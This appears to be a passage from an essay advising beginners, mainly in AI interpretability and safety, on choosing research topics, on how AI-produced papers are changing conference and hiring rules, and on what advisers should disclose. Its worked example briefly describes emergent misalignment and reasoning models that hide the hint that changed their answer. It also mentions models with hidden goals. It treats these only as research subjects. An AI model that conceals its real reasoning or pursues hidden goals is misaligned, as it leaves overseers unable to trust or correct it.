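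But a study of fields that rose and fell leaves out topics that never caught on, and a student has to choose a topic before knowing whether it will. Suppose one new topic in five takes off, and papers in it get twice the usual number of citations, while papers in the other four get half. A student who picked a new topic at random would then get 20 percent fewer citations per paper than usual, on average, even though studies of the successful topics would show a large advantage. The biomedical researchers who entered areas just before they collapsed took this kind of risk, and they published less for years afterwards.

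### Where the advice conflicts

In his 2025 guide to interpretability, Nanda tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then start doing research. For the next two to four weeks they should do throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, without worrying whether the results are new. After that they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising. He recommends first learning the skills with the fastest feedback, and learning to choose good problems later.

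The biologist Uri Alon gave nearly the opposite advice about choosing a problem in a 2009 article. He suggested comparing problems by their feasibility and by how much interesting knowledge they would produce. He thought beginners should favour feasible problems and take on harder ones as they gain experience. But he also had a rule that new members of his laboratory should not commit to a problem in their first three months.

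Much of this conflict comes from differences in how much time students have. Three months is about 5 percent of a five-year PhD, so Alon's students could take that long to choose a problem they might work on for years. A student with only three months would have no time left to work on the problem. Experiments also take longer in biology. An interpretability student can drop a bad idea and test another the next day, so trying an idea quickly may teach them more than thinking about it for longer.

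Richard Hamming saw no point in working on an important problem without a way to attack it. In a 1986 talk, he said that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one. A beginner can keep such a list but may not recognise a workable approach. Nanda warns that new researchers often become confident in their ideas before they learn to spot the bad ones. Until they learn this, working on a problem suggested by a mentor may be safer than trusting their own sense of what is promising.

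80,000 Hours recommends working on problems that others neglect for bad reasons. That advice is about where an additional person would do the most good, but a beginner may learn faster in a crowded area, because neglected areas tend to have fewer mentors, tutorials and shared tools. A student could reasonably train in a crowded area and then move to a neglected one that is close enough for the skills to carry over and the pivot penalty to stay small.

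### What AI changes

AI systems can now do much of the work that supervisors used to give beginners. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that simple AI agents could already solve the kind of test where researchers had to find a model's hidden goal. By August 2026, papers of major-conference quality done almost entirely by AI were becoming more frequent in theoretical computer science, according to *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026).

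An easy paper is therefore weaker evidence of ability. Suppose half of all applicants are strong researchers. If 80 percent of the strong ones and 20 percent of the others can produce a certain kind of paper, an applicant who has one is 80 percent likely to be strong. If AI raises those shares to 95 and 80 percent, an applicant with such a paper is only 54 percent likely to be strong, which is barely higher than the 50 percent a committee would assume without seeing the paper.

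*Explaining the New Policies* describes the rules that STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted for 2027. The organisers worried that authors could now make progress on important problems without understanding them. They limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymity, and made all submissions public. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, about twice as many as in the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

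Every submission also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a person has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A student who let an AI system write a proof would still have to explain why the main steps work.

Some of the new submission limits could hurt newcomers. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) points out that students may suffer if a prolific adviser has already used up five submissions. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, is limiting submissions from teams in which nobody is qualified to review. The year before, it discarded a quarter of such teams' papers without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The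 organisers said many of these teams' papers were excellent, but a beginner without an experienced co-author now has fewer chances to submit.

Hiring may change too. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) endorses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards. Committees would also test more carefully whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the ideas at a blackboard. The limit would not apply to older papers, so people who built a long record before the cut-off would keep that advantage.

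A student can't assume that every employer will follow this advice. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that every European hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. Fortnow repeats a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count." A sensible compromise might be to publish one or two modest papers early, then put most of the remaining effort into work that would be among the student's best three papers.

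The same tools also let a beginner attempt more. Nanda mentions that one of the people he mentored took a day to build a working agent for comparing two models. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers in which James Evans and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers and advanced faster in their careers. More ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. The study also found that AI favoured established fields over new ideas. A student who asks an AI system for a promising topic may get the same suggestion as many others.

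How much a beginner gains from using AI agents depends on what they do with the time saved. If an agent can run a week's experiments in a day, the student could spend the other four days repeating the result on another model and looking for simpler explanations. That would make the result more trustworthy and help the student explain it to other researchers. A student who used those days to produce four more papers might have a longer publication record but learn much less.

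### A student with three months

Suppose a student with a year of machine learning experience has 13 weeks and is considering two subfields. The first is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behavior makes it behave badly in other areas. The second is about whether a reasoning model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. For example, a model may change its answer after seeing a hint but never mention the hint. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes on interpretability, calls the second subfield the most compelling open direction. All figures below are invented.

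In the first week, the student writes down 20 questions in each subfield and searches for existing answers, including under older names. The student also collects 40 findings in each subfield from hackathon entries and student projects whose authors couldn't see one another's work, and counts how many findings appear only once. Dividing that count by 40 gives the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next such finding will be new.

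The student then sends these results to two researchers from neighbouring fields who won't supervise the project or share credit for it. Each estimates how likely this student, using current AI tools, is to get a result that referees accept within ten weeks, and how likely a safety team would be to use such a result.

| Evidence | Emergent misalignment | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions somebody had already answered | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
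| Findings that appeared only once | 14 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Chance that the next finding is new | 35% | 70% |
| Forecasts of an accepted result | 60% and 50% | 40% and 20% |
| Chance that a safety team uses an accepted result (average) | 5% | 25% |

The first three rows favour written reasoning, but not decisively. If the two subfields were equally well explored, luck would produce a gap as large as 9 to 3 about 8 percent of the time. The lack of duplicates might also mean that few beginners can do the work, which would explain why the outsiders are less optimistic about it.

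The forecasts average a 55 percent chance that the student gets a result accepted in emergent misalignment and a 30 percent chance in written reasoning. An accepted result has a 5 percent chance of being useful in emergent misalignment and a 25 percent chance in written reasoning, so the student's overall chance of producing a useful result is about 3 percent in the first field and 7.5 percent in the second. The student should lean towards emergent misalignment if they want to build a record of accepted results, and towards written reasoning if they want to produce something useful.

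Next comes a two-week trial, with one week in each subfield. The student sets the same milestone for both: reproduce a published result, make one new measurement, and rule out the simplest alternative explanation. Suppose that 80 percent of students who would eventually succeed reach this milestone in a week, along with 30 percent of those who would eventually fail. Bayes' rule then gives the new chance of success, where p is the forecast before the trial:

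chance after reaching the milestone = 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p))

chance after missing it = 0.2p ÷ (0.2p + 0.7(1 − p))

In each cell below, the first number is for emergent misalignment and the second for written reasoning.

| Where the student reaches the milestone | Chance of an accepted result | Chance of a useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Both subfields | 77% and 53% | 4% and 13% |
| Emergent misalignment only | 77% and 11% | 4% and 3% |
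| Written reasoning only | 26% and 53% | 1% and 13% |
| Neither | 26% and 11% | 1% and 3% |

A student who mainly wants to build a track record should switch from emergent misalignment to written reasoning only after missing the milestone in emergent misalignment and reaching it in written reasoning. A student who mainly wants to be useful should switch from written reasoning to emergent misalignment only if those results are reversed. If the student misses the milestone in both, it may be better to try a third subfield or treat the remaining ten weeks as practice.

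The trial raises the chance of an accepted result from 55 to about 60 percent, but it raises the chance of a useful one by less than half a percentage point. A student who wants to be useful would do better to check the 5 and 25 percent estimates, for example by asking someone on a safety team what they would do with each result. If the figure for emergent misalignment were above 14 percent instead of 5, that subfield would be the better choice even before the trial.

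A badly chosen milestone would make the trial nearly useless. If 60 percent of eventual successes and 45 percent of eventual failures could reach it, emergent misalignment would remain the better choice for building a record whatever happened in those two weeks. Reproducing a result with published code might be such a milestone, since an AI agent could do it for almost anyone. Before the trial, the student can ask whether any outcome would change the decision. If not, it makes more sense to start on the preferred project straight away.

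### What advisers should disclose

Advisers can gain from a student's choice of topic even when the student doesn't. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) found that mentors tended to get most of their citations from their main topics. During their first ten years, former students got about as many citations from their mentor's main topic as from the mentor's secondary topics, but later they got significantly more from the secondary topics. An adviser who recommends their own main topic may sincerely believe in it and may be able to give much better help with it, but the student should know that the adviser also benefits from having more people work on it.

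Nanda's guide is fairly open about his stake in interpretability. He calls his enthusiasm for the field "incredibly biased", says that many of his links are to his own work, and invites readers to apply to the programme where he mentors. He also suggests looking at other areas of AI safety that may be more neglected. Readers can take this into account when they judge his advice.

Second-hand advice makes an adviser's influence harder to see. *The Field at a Glance*, from April 2026, calls interpretability "young, accessible, and full of opportunities", much as Nanda did in 2022. Its author says the views draw heavily on Nanda's writing, so a student who read both would be wrong to count them as two independent opinions. Many people, however, repeat an adviser's view without saying where they got it.

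The most useful thing an adviser can tell a student is what happened to everyone who took the same advice. "Five of my students published within six months" is more encouraging if six students took the advice than if 25 did. The adviser should count those who left the field, and say how many hours the successful ones worked and how much help they had. The student can also fairly ask whether the adviser needs someone for a funded project, expects to be a co-author, or built the tool the student would use.

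Senior researchers may hesitate to be this frank with nervous students. Canonne (2026) argues in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* that they have a duty to reassure younger colleagues without lying to them, and then to do whatever they can to make things work out. An adviser could do this by giving the student honest odds and taking on some of the risk. For example, the adviser could agree with the student on a date to review the project, and promise to help find a new one if it has failed by then.
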